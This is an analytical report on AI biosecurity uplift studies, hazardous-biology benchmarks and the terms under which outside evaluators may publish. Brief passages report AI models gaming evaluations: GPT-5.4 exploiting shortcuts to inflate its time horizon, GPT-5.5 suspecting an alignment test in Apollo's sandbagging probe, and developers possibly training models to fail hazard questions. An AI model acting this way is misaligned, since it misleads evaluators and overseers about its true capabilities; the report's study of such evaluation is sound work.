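Outsiders can check the statistics because Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and statistical plan. They did not post the participants' chat transcripts or laboratory notebooks, but some outside researchers have seen them. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed this material for SecureBio and the research institute RAND and found that the models had often given bad advice. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting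 past one planning step. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded.

So poor advice probably caused some of what had looked like a lack of hands-on skill. That makes the original finding less reassuring, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial could well show more uplift.

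Active Site deserves credit for letting people with access to its raw material publish a less comfortable reading of its result. But these people had connections to the trial. Hong and colleagues thank both SecureBio and RAND for help with it, and their acknowledgements name two of the four people who wrote the reanalysis. A critic without those connections might find the transcripts much harder to get.

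### If the result had been alarming

If 19 of the 77 people with AI had completed the core sequence, and only four of the 76 without AI, the board would have had a much harder decision about whether to authorise publication. That difference is roughly the fivefold uplift that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine. The Forum had already published guidance relevant to such a decision.

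The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into what evaluators should publish, what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private. Main findings normally belong in the public tier, but the Forum notes that this may depend on the findings. Some experts think evaluators should be more open than usual when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish something much vaguer, such as an overall level of risk.

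Under that approach, the public might have learned that the trial had found a "high" risk without ever seeing the two percentages. It is harder to guess whether the public would have learned which models were involved, because the guidance favours naming a model that is already public, as all of these were, but advises against naming one with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

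Some caution would have been reasonable, because would-be attackers learn from an alarming result that chatbots are worth trying, and it might draw their attention to a method they had not considered. But the tasks, participants and statistics would have been the same as in the real paper, and the board thought those safe to publish. The dangerous material would have been the transcripts in which the models' advice worked, and the real paper left the transcripts out anyway. The two percentages would have been little practical use to an attacker, but governments would have had good reason to want them, because they would have shown how much depended on the companies' filters.

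Publishing reassuring results in full and worrying results only in outline also limits how much readers can learn from the reassuring ones. If several teams ran trials like this one and followed the Forum's guidance, most of the detailed papers would be reassuring. Even if each paper were honest, together they would make the models look safer than they are.

Keeping the trial secret would have been difficult because the Forum had announced it, 153 people had taken part, and 77 forecasters had been waiting for the results. A more likely failure is that the companies would have known the results while everyone else waited. The Forum's members had signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons, so they already had a way to share the results privately.

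People who followed the Forum's own publications might not have learned of the trial. The Forum's December 2025 annual report does not mention it. Its list of publications has entries up to the end of July 2026 but none for the results, even though the paper came out in February and the results were good news.

In its summary of the trial, Active Site said it was committed to repeating the study and invited funders to collaborate. It has also advertised for a biologist to pilot new study designs and produce materials for more uplift studies. An organisation seeking funders for future studies might hesitate to oppose a board that included two of its funders, although nothing suggests that Active Site ever needed to.

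A few commitments made before the first session would have removed most of these doubts. The funders could have agreed that the board would release both success rates and the names of the models by a fixed date, whatever the results. They could have allowed the board to withhold only hazardous details, and let their own representatives advise but not vote. In his essay for METR, Righetti urges companies to decide in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards, and to have those safeguards ready. He would like to see trials of this kind about every six months, so funders should have opportunities to plan publication in advance too.

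## Los Alamos and OpenAI: a government laboratory that paid for its own study

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, also does biology research. The US Energy Department owns it, and a contractor, Triad National Security, runs it. In July 2024 the laboratory agreed to work with OpenAI to test whether AI models help people with hands-on laboratory tasks. OpenAI supplied the models, but Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget so, unlike Active Site, it did not need industry money.

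### A plan that shrank

OpenAI (2024) originally planned to test GPT-4o and a real-time voice system that it had not yet released. Experts and novices would both take part, and they could show the model their equipment through a camera instead of describing it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that earlier work had found "mild uplift" from GPT-4, but only on written tasks.

The researchers first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio as well as text. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly used written instructions instead. ChatGPT also kept telling them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The team switched to o1, a reasoning model that volunteers used through text alone. This seemed to solve the problem, although some people complained that its long answers slowed them down. The final study included no experts, and the researchers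 did not explain why.

In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) announced that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", without mentioning how few people had taken part or how the comparison group had done. The paper on the study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), is dated 15 December 2025, 17 months after the partnership began. It describes the results more cautiously, only as consistent with uplift.

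### Ten employees and one protein

The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory biology experience. They randomly gave five of them ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. Everyone had to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. On the first day they put new DNA into the bacteria, on the second they grew a colony and switched on production of the protein, and on the third they prepared a sample for an instrument that could detect it. Anyone who failed could try again.

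| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and the instrument detected proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The last two rows come from the paper's record of each participant, because its text is inconsistent. The text mentions only one additional person in the internet group finishing on the second attempt, but gives a total of three, which would require two additional people. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as detecting the protein, so by that definition the final difference was one person.

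The larger gap on the first attempt could also easily be luck. If ChatGPT made no difference, at least three of the four finishers would still be in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more finishers would have met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The task was also too easy for the study to detect much uplift, because most of the internet group eventually finished without the model. Specialists had helped volunteers who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt, so neither group relied only on its assigned tools. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that future studies make the work harder by limiting time or mislabelling samples. They also suggest splitting the procedure into independent stages, as the Active Site trial did, so that people who fail early can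 still attempt the rest. In their own study, only four of the ten reached the third day on the first attempt.

### Observation instead of significance tests

The researchers call their study a pilot because they mainly wanted to learn whether anyone could measure this kind of uplift, and how. But they argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies in general, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record which mistakes people make at each stage and how they use the model.

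The red button shows what observation can add, since a pass rate would not have revealed the problem. Knowing about it suggests that models could refuse to give detailed instructions on operating common laboratory equipment as a safeguard. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also considers such failures more informative than the completion rates, though it calls for larger studies.

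However, Romero-Severson and colleagues go too far in suggesting that uplift studies do not currently need to give a single yes-or-no answer. A company deciding whether to release a model needs one, and descriptions of confused volunteers cannot establish whether the model has crossed a threshold such as Anthropic's fivefold one. The much larger Active Site trial could at least show that an enormous effect was unlikely.

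The study should have been larger even by the researchers' own rule of thumb. They suggest that the number of people in the group using AI should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up on the model after a recent failure. If that chance is 1%, the group needs 100 people. A group of five would fit a chance of 20%, which seems high for a determined attacker.

The paper also contains few of the observations that its authors value highly, although detailed description was supposed to replace the precise estimate it lacks. They devote one paragraph of results to these observations, much of it about the version of ChatGPT they had abandoned, and they publish no transcripts or observers' notes.

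### The laboratory's money and the company's models

The study's main funding came from Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a programme that receives 5% to 6% of Los Alamos's operating budget. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, such programmes turn part of a laboratory's overhead into research money that it can spend at its discretion. The grant was a "Director's Initiative", according to Los Alamos's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*. Senior leaders champion these projects, which must pass a technical review but do not compete with one another for money.

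OpenAI paid no fee for the study, so it could not pressure Los Alamos by threatening to withhold future payments. But the laboratory had other reasons to stay on good terms with the company. The initiative that funded the study was meant to help Los Alamos deploy AI as well as assess its risks. By December 2025 OpenAI had installed its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at the three national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. On 18 December, three days after the date on the paper, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Energy Department to explore further collaboration. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) presents the biology work as part of this partnership.

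The authors disclose conflicts more candidly than Active Site does. They state that OpenAI provided access to the models and then declare no "other" conflicts, which treats free access as a conflict. They also thank two OpenAI employees for technical help. They don't mention the supercomputer or the wider partnership, but conflict statements usually cover the authors' own interests, not their employer's.

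All four authors work at Los Alamos, and so did the volunteers. The laboratory's own human subjects board approved the study. Such a board can protect volunteers, but it does not provide an outside view of whether the laboratory is too lenient with a partner. An advisory board like Active Site's might have provided that view, but the study had none.

### Who can hold back a Los Alamos paper

Los Alamos gives a document an LA-UR number to show that it has been through classification review and is unclassified. Templeton (2021), in *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles*, describes the process for one part of the laboratory. The author uploads the finished document and names two different people to review it, a line manager and a "derivative classifier". The laboratory's Classification Office then reviews the document and assigns the number.

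A derivative classifier is an employee whom the laboratory has trained to check documents against government guides to what is secret. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) bars classifiers from classifying information that the guides do not cover, and it counts classifying a document too highly as an error. An author who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Classification Office and then to the Energy Department, or go straight to the department. Rules this specific would probably help a university team that disagrees with a sponsor about what counts as confidential.

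Other grounds for withholding a paper are looser. Under the 2018 rules, a line manager could mark unclassified material "Official Use Only" even if no classification guide called for it. According to an older page from the Los Alamos library, documents meant for the public are also checked for "potentially sensitive information". That phrase is close to the vague label that MIT's faculty committee had advised the university to refuse.

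Department rules also encourage openness. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires laboratories to make research results public promptly unless they fall into a protected category, such as classified or export-controlled information. Before publishing research on a topic that the department restricts, a laboratory must notify the office that sponsored it. CSLDF's *Guide to Scientific Integrity at DOE* (2020), from a legal defence group for scientists, reported that the department then prohibited federal supervisors from suppressing findings or pressing contractors to do so, and had a similar rule for managers at its contractors. But the guide warned that the rule for federal staff did not cover political appointees or public affairs officials unless they were supervisors.

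The 2024 announcement and the 2025 update both carry LA-UR numbers, but the paper does not. It may still have been reviewed, but readers can't confirm that from the paper. Work on insulin-producing bacteria may also have needed less scrutiny than most subjects, because the Classification Office does not have to review work in areas the laboratory has already designated as unclassified.

Neither the paper nor the two partners' announcements say whether OpenAI could read the draft, ask for changes or delay publication. Disclosing this would have been as useful to readers as disclosing the funding.

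Classification rules would matter much more if Los Alamos tested a model on real weapons questions. A collection of unclassified facts can be classified if the selection itself reveals enough, so a benchmark could be classified even if none of its questions were. Energy Department policy also forbids staff from telling people without a security clearance whether classified information in public sources is accurate, and publishing a mark for a chatbot's answer would reveal whether the answer was accurate. If a model correctly described a classified step in making a weapon, a Los Alamos expert might be one of the few people able to recognise this, but probably could not publish the mark.

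The same process might miss dangerous biology that is not secret. A classifier checks whether the guides classify the information, not whether it could help someone grow a pathogen. Sinkula notes that the laboratory's classifiers are almost always specialists in physical science or engineering. The check for sensitive information might catch a hazardous biological protocol, but only if someone involved knew enough to recognise the danger.

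### Access, and the age of the model

Los Alamos did not depend heavily on OpenAI for the study it eventually published. ChatGPT o1 was a commercial product, so the laboratory could have bought subscriptions if the company had withdrawn its support. The original plan would have made the laboratory much more dependent on the company, because only OpenAI could provide the unreleased voice system.

A study of more hazardous work would also need OpenAI's cooperation. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not say whether the model's safeguards were on, but this probably did not matter because a model is unlikely to refuse to help with insulin. For a task closer to making a weapon, OpenAI would probably have to provide a version without safeguards. Even if the laboratory paid all the other costs, it might be unable to run the experiment without the company's permission.

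The results were also out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had released o1's successor, o3, in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. By contrast, SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio could work that quickly because it tested the model and its safeguards directly and did not have to train and supervise novices in a laboratory.

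Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat a laboratory study for every new model. They propose running one or more large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where models help people. Researchers could then build a benchmark around those points and run it on each release. A government laboratory with its own money seems well suited to running the large experiments, because it does not have to finish before a product launch.

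Los Alamos could probably afford it, too. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026) gives laboratory directors "broad flexibility" in running the programme that funded the pilot. In fiscal year 2025 Los Alamos spent $49 million on 19 Director's Initiatives. The average, about $2.6 million, is more than the Active Site trial cost.

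## Biology question sets: who may see the questions

Most groups that write biology benchmarks decide for themselves who may see their questions, because they have no classification rules like those that settle who may read a hazardous document at Los Alamos. One team of academics, non-profits and companies published its questions. SecureBio shares its tests with people it approves, or runs them itself on a company's model. Nemesys Insights, a private company, finished about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but the prompts could not be released until after a hazard review.

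An attacker could learn from the questions, and a developer could train a model on them. Developers usually want a high score, but on a test of hazardous knowledge a low score makes the model look safer. A developer could train its model to fail or refuse those particular questions while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact.

### Open questions and a restricted reading list

The open set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that existing tests were private and covered only a few routes to harm, which limited outside research on making models safer. The team came from 15 universities, two non-profits (SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety), the data company Scale AI and a few other companies, including the AI developer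 xAI. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. The paper's acknowledgements mention support for three individual authors but no funder for the whole benchmark.

The WMDP team wanted to publish questions about weapons without helping anyone build one, so it wrote questions about knowledge one step away from the hazard. Its scheme treats school biology as harmless and a recipe for smallpox as far too dangerous to print. WMDP tests knowledge in between, such as reverse genetics, the procedure that the Active Site trial broke into separate tasks. The questions about releasing a pathogen cover only what is already public about historical attacks.

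The team removed any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. Anyone can now download the questions without applying, and nothing prevents a developer from training on them.

The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions but kept them as a private set. WMDP is partly a test of unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge. Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Both before and after unlearning, the model did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. So it had lost more than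 the answers to the public questions, although it had also lost some introductory virology. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because they do not have the private questions.

For biology, the unlearning material came from the papers the team had used to write the questions. This collection is not open. SecureBio's request form asks applicants for their institutions and for the name and affiliation of every collaborator who may have access. Academics must include the head of their research group. Applicants agree not to share the collection with anyone else without permission.

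The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the hazard presumably lies in the selection, which shows which papers matter. Similarly, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified at Los Alamos. But the vetting looks light, and the form may serve more to record who has the collection than to keep anyone out. An applicant with no institution may enter "N/A", and applicants are told to send an email if the data have not arrived within 24 hours.

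WMDP is now a weak measure of danger. In 2024 an open model, Yi-34B, answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly, which left little room for later models to show improvement. WMDP remains more useful for testing unlearning, where researchers want the score to fall. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both used it for this, still with Zephyr-7B. The WMDP paper lists 4,157 questions, but the set in use in 2026 has about 3,670, including roughly 1,270 on biology.

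### Tests that SecureBio shares or runs itself

The Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's best-known benchmark, originally had 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images. The Frontier Model Forum supported it through the AI Safety Fund. In June 2025 the Forum said the questions were available to safety teams, regulators and academics working on AI and biosecurity.

SecureBio modelled its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test on the virology test, but chose pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially likely to be misused. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists it among SecureBio's non-public benchmarks. SecureBio's grants in 2025 came from the Forum and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, but the review does not identify which funder paid for this test.

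SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading AI companies, so some of the companies it evaluates are its customers. Their industry body also funds SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio has given companies training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their own data. Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule against selling companies advice on fixing problems, which might well forbid this help if the companies paid for it.

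Some companies run the tests themselves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes how the company tested its first open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. Reflection AI marked the answers to four SecureBio tests, so it must have had the correct answers as well as the questions. These are the releases it used:

| Test | Release | Questions used | Expert score | Best of 13 open models |
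|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 21 August 2025 | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 27 February 2026 | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 9 July 2026 | 100 | 31% | 61% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | 24 July 2026 | 107 of 279 | 21.1% | 56.4% |

Reflection AI left out the other 172 virology questions because they need images. The expert scores are reference points from SecureBio. For most of these tests, the experts answered only questions in their own fields.

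When SecureBio runs a private test for a company, it keeps the solutions and reports only overall scores, so the company cannot tell which questions its model got wrong. A company that runs the model on its own servers could presumably still record the questions. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, and checks for this by regularly testing models on a held-out set. If a developer had trained a model to fail the shared questions, the model would do suspiciously well on the held-out ones. SecureBio also adds canary strings, distinctive sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find.

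The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) tests whether a model can complete biology tasks on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments or programming a laboratory robot. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) published the scoring criteria in *ABC-Bench*. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers must contact SecureBio to use the benchmark. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. But all three involved programming, where SecureBio found that models most consistently outpaced the experts, so the comparison partly measured how well biologists write code.

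### Prompts without an answer key

The Frontier Model Forum also supported the Nemesys Insights prompts through the AI Safety Fund. In June 2025 the Forum announced that the work was complete but that the dataset, a tool for using it and the related papers would have to wait for an information hazard review. It did not say who would carry out the review, how long it would take or who could apply for the prompts afterwards.

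The papers have since come out. The third, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), describes a pilot of the finished set of 1,010 prompts. All the authors worked for Nemesys or another private company, Frontier Design Group. There appear to be no public terms for getting the prompts, so a university biologist who wanted to check them would not know whether it was possible to apply.

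The prompts ask for long written answers, and Nemesys supplies no answer key. Ackerman and colleagues argue that this makes it less hazardous to name real biological warfare agents, which many other benchmarks replace with safer stand-ins. They wanted to use the real names because a model may have learned different things about a notorious bacterium than about a common laboratory one. For example, there is less public guidance on handling plague in a laboratory, but plenty of history about its use as a weapon. Nemesys also made a version that leaves the bacterium's name blank, which would presumably be safer to share.

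Without an answer key, a computer cannot mark the answers. Fifteen specialists had to rate 942 responses, roughly 200 to 400 each, on five scales, including accuracy, completeness and danger to the public. This is slow, and experts may disagree about how dangerous an answer is. Without a key, a developer can't train its model on the correct answers, but a developer that had the 1,010 prompts could still train its model to refuse them all.

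Ackerman and colleagues tested an open model but withheld its name. It refused so few prompts that they thought publicising its performance might be an information hazard. Withholding the name may have been sensible, but an outsider would need both the prompts and the model's name to repeat the pilot.

Marking schemes can be hazardous too. Reflection AI worked with Nemesys on a scheme for judging novices' written plans to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The scheme leaves out several key indicators of a workable plan so that it cannot serve as a guide, which means a plan could score well and still lack something essential.

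### Novices and the restricted questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) is a study in which people took SecureBio's restricted tests. It is the computer-based study that the University of Virginia's commentary ranked alongside the Active Site trial. Of its 19 authors, seven worked at SecureBio, five worked at Scale AI, and another three had contributed while at Scale AI. Three were at the University of California, Berkeley, and one was at Oxford.

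The study used eight sets of tasks, at least five of them from SecureBio. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, attempted longer coding tasks. Most did just one, either with or without AI. The longest task had a time limit of 13 hours. People working with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

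To protect the questions, the researchers gave each test a code name and made participants agree not to share what they saw. The researchers who collected the data could not see the answers to the restricted questions.

The paper's main result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the difference. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. Novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the virology test, and 41.3% and 10.4% on the human pathogen test.

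Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology and human pathogen tests. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so some participants must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

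Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. This may understate how well the stricter models' safeguards work. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions when SecureBio tested it directly. But Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it, since they had plenty of other models to ask, as an attacker would.

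### Why the laboratory trial found so much less

In the Active Site trial, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the contrast with the other study, because both studies used models available in mid-2025.

A more likely reason is that a model can answer a question by itself but cannot grow cells. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 80.5% of participants with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions, and they could simply submit those answers. In the laboratory, people had to understand the advice and carry it out by hand, and they often could not tell for days whether it had worked.

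The studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted individual answers, so even occasional help from a model could raise the score. For its main result, Active Site counted only people who completed three difficult tasks, and very few did. Its results for single tasks, especially cell culture, look somewhat closer to Zhang and colleagues'.

One of the computer tasks suggests another reason. On a long virology exercise, novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that explained the method, so a model had less to add. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result deserves less weight than the others. Still, people in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to find protocols and videos online, which may also have narrowed the gap between those with and without AI.

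### What openness and secrecy cost

Two of the eight question sets in the novice study, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, were public. A few participants found the exact questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. If people with no training in biology could find the questions with a web search, AI companies could easily collect them by accident when gathering training data from the web.

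Restricting access to a test helps to prevent leaks, but the test can still become less informative as models improve. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% on the full virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Models can still score higher, but beating the experts no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. SecureBio now posts all its scores on a public dashboard, partly to show when tests reach this point.

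Anyone can follow the scores on the dashboard, but the scores don't help a critic who doubts the questions. Each question on the virology test lists four to ten statements, and people get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question fully right only about 21% of the time, which is close to what experts score. Experts could therefore score this low even if they know most of the material. Ambiguous statements could also contribute to the low marks, but a critic would need to see the questions to check for them.

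Revisions are difficult to check for the same reason. The virology test had 322 questions in April 2026, and version 2, released in July, has 279. Without seeing both versions, an outsider cannot tell whether the test became harder or easier.

In most subjects, examiners can deal with this by publishing old exams once they have written new ones. That works less well for biological weapons, because a hazardous question is still hazardous after everyone stops using it. Many people who have access to the questions are also not well placed to criticise the tests, because they work for SecureBio, collaborate with it, or work for companies that need its permission to keep using the tests.

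A better check would be to let an outside group read the restricted questions in confidence and publish an assessment of their quality. SecureBio could choose specialists who did not help write the test and who take no work from AI companies. The specialists could report how many answers they disputed without publishing the questions. Evaluators already ask AI companies for similar access to unreleased models, so they would have little reason to refuse it for their own tests.

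## Testing before release: what evaluators may publish

When SecureBio tests a model before its release, it doesn't share its test answers with the company, which gives access to the model only to testers it has chosen. Those testers usually sign a confidentiality agreement, so what they can tell the public afterwards depends largely on what the agreement defines as confidential.

### OpenAI's contract terms

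OpenAI published extracts from its agreements in November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Some testers apply their own methods to early versions of a model. Others review the methods of OpenAI's own experiments. Specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys. Before releasing GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI gave experts a version that would answer any request. The experts tried their own biological scenarios and rated how much the model would help a novice.

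OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results.

Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they want to publish. The company describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract wording is broader. Testers may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's written approval, and the contract extracts give no deadline and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing, though other clauses may. A university with rules like MIT's could not accept the extracts as written, because MIT does not let sponsors approve content. OpenAI has since said that it does not want to approve whole reports, so its practice may be less restrictive than the contract wording.

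The definition of confidential information could restrict testers even more. It covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish, along with the model's outputs and the tester's own work on it. It also treats each version of a model separately. Suppose a tester finds in August that an early version answers 60% of a set of hazardous questions. OpenAI then retrains the model, and the version it releases in September answers 45%. The tester can run the September version as an ordinary customer and publish that result, but the 60% stays confidential because OpenAI never released the August version. The public would not learn how capable the model had been before the company changed it, or that an outside test might have prompted the change.

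Another extract, apparently from a different agreement, ends confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets. By then the model would probably be obsolete. One extract also makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester who thought them unfair could not have made them public. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the terms.

OpenAI was also unusually open about one methodology review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods instead. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

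### What companies told a survey

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI companies which publication arrangements applied to their outside testers. They could select more than one. OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI gave these answers:

| Arrangement | Zhipu AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out | Yes | Yes, if they test the released model |
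| Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction | Yes | Yes |
| The company promises in advance to print an independent report without redactions | Yes | No |
| The company publishes the report after review and possible redaction | Yes | Yes |
| The company writes its own summary of the findings | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Findings stay internal | No | No |

xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question.

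OpenAI's first answer concedes very little, because any customer can test a released model and publish the results, although testers who do so uninvited may need legal protection. OpenAI added that evaluators need its approval to publish results from before the release. It also has the final say over its system card, the report a company publishes with a new model, but it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it.

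Zhipu's answers look more generous because it selected the promise to publish an unredacted report. But it would not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether it kept that promise. It also wrote that it "intend[s]" to share the model with them, which leaves some doubt about whether any testing had happened.

The longest continuous access any evaluator had was more than three weeks at Zhipu and more than two weeks at OpenAI. The survey asked only for the longest period, so other evaluators may have had much less. Zhipu switched off its safety filters for testers, while OpenAI also gave some testers a version without the training that makes a model refuse. Such a version is valuable because a model with its filters off may still refuse a question it could answer.

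### How much the evaluator sees

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels, so that evaluators can tell readers briefly how much they saw. The levels are black-box access to the model with minimal information about it, grey-box access with substantial information, and white-box access with comprehensive information.

Information from the developer can matter as much as access to the model. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had ten business days with the model and ran only a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR could not have gathered nearly as much on its own in that time, but it had to trust the company's figures.

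The work was unpaid. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR explained this process at the top of the copy on its own website.

Deeper access can also change how an evaluator interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. Apollo let GPT-5.5 believe that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not deliberately underperforming. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured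 than the evidence justified.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires companies that sign it and build the most capable models to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate security and a willingness to protect confidential information. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice, and Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to fill this gap. Without a definition, a company could call a week of black-box access appropriate, and an evaluator would have little basis for objecting.

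### What a useful report contains

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is mainly advice on reporting. It recommends that evaluators explain what claim a test supports, what the tasks involved, which model version and safeguards they tested, and how much computing power and how many attempts they allowed. It also recommends that they explain how they checked for problems such as refusals, leaked questions and cheating.

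These details can change a conclusion. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers of the successful runs then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about six hours.

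The budget for a test can matter nearly as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens and didn't disclose this would have made the model look much safer than it was. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it capped its testers' queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers. According to OpenAI's own advice, a report on such a test should disclose the cap.

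However, the playbook makes all these disclosures subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI therefore recommends full reports while keeping contract terms that could prevent them. Whether an evaluator can follow the advice depends on how narrowly OpenAI interprets this exception.

The playbook also slightly limits the evaluator's choice of method. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding tool. This is sensible as a minimum, because a model does worse on long tasks if the surrounding software doesn't keep track of earlier steps. It would be a problem only if OpenAI used the request to discourage other methods.

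### SecureBio's rules and the AEF-1 standard

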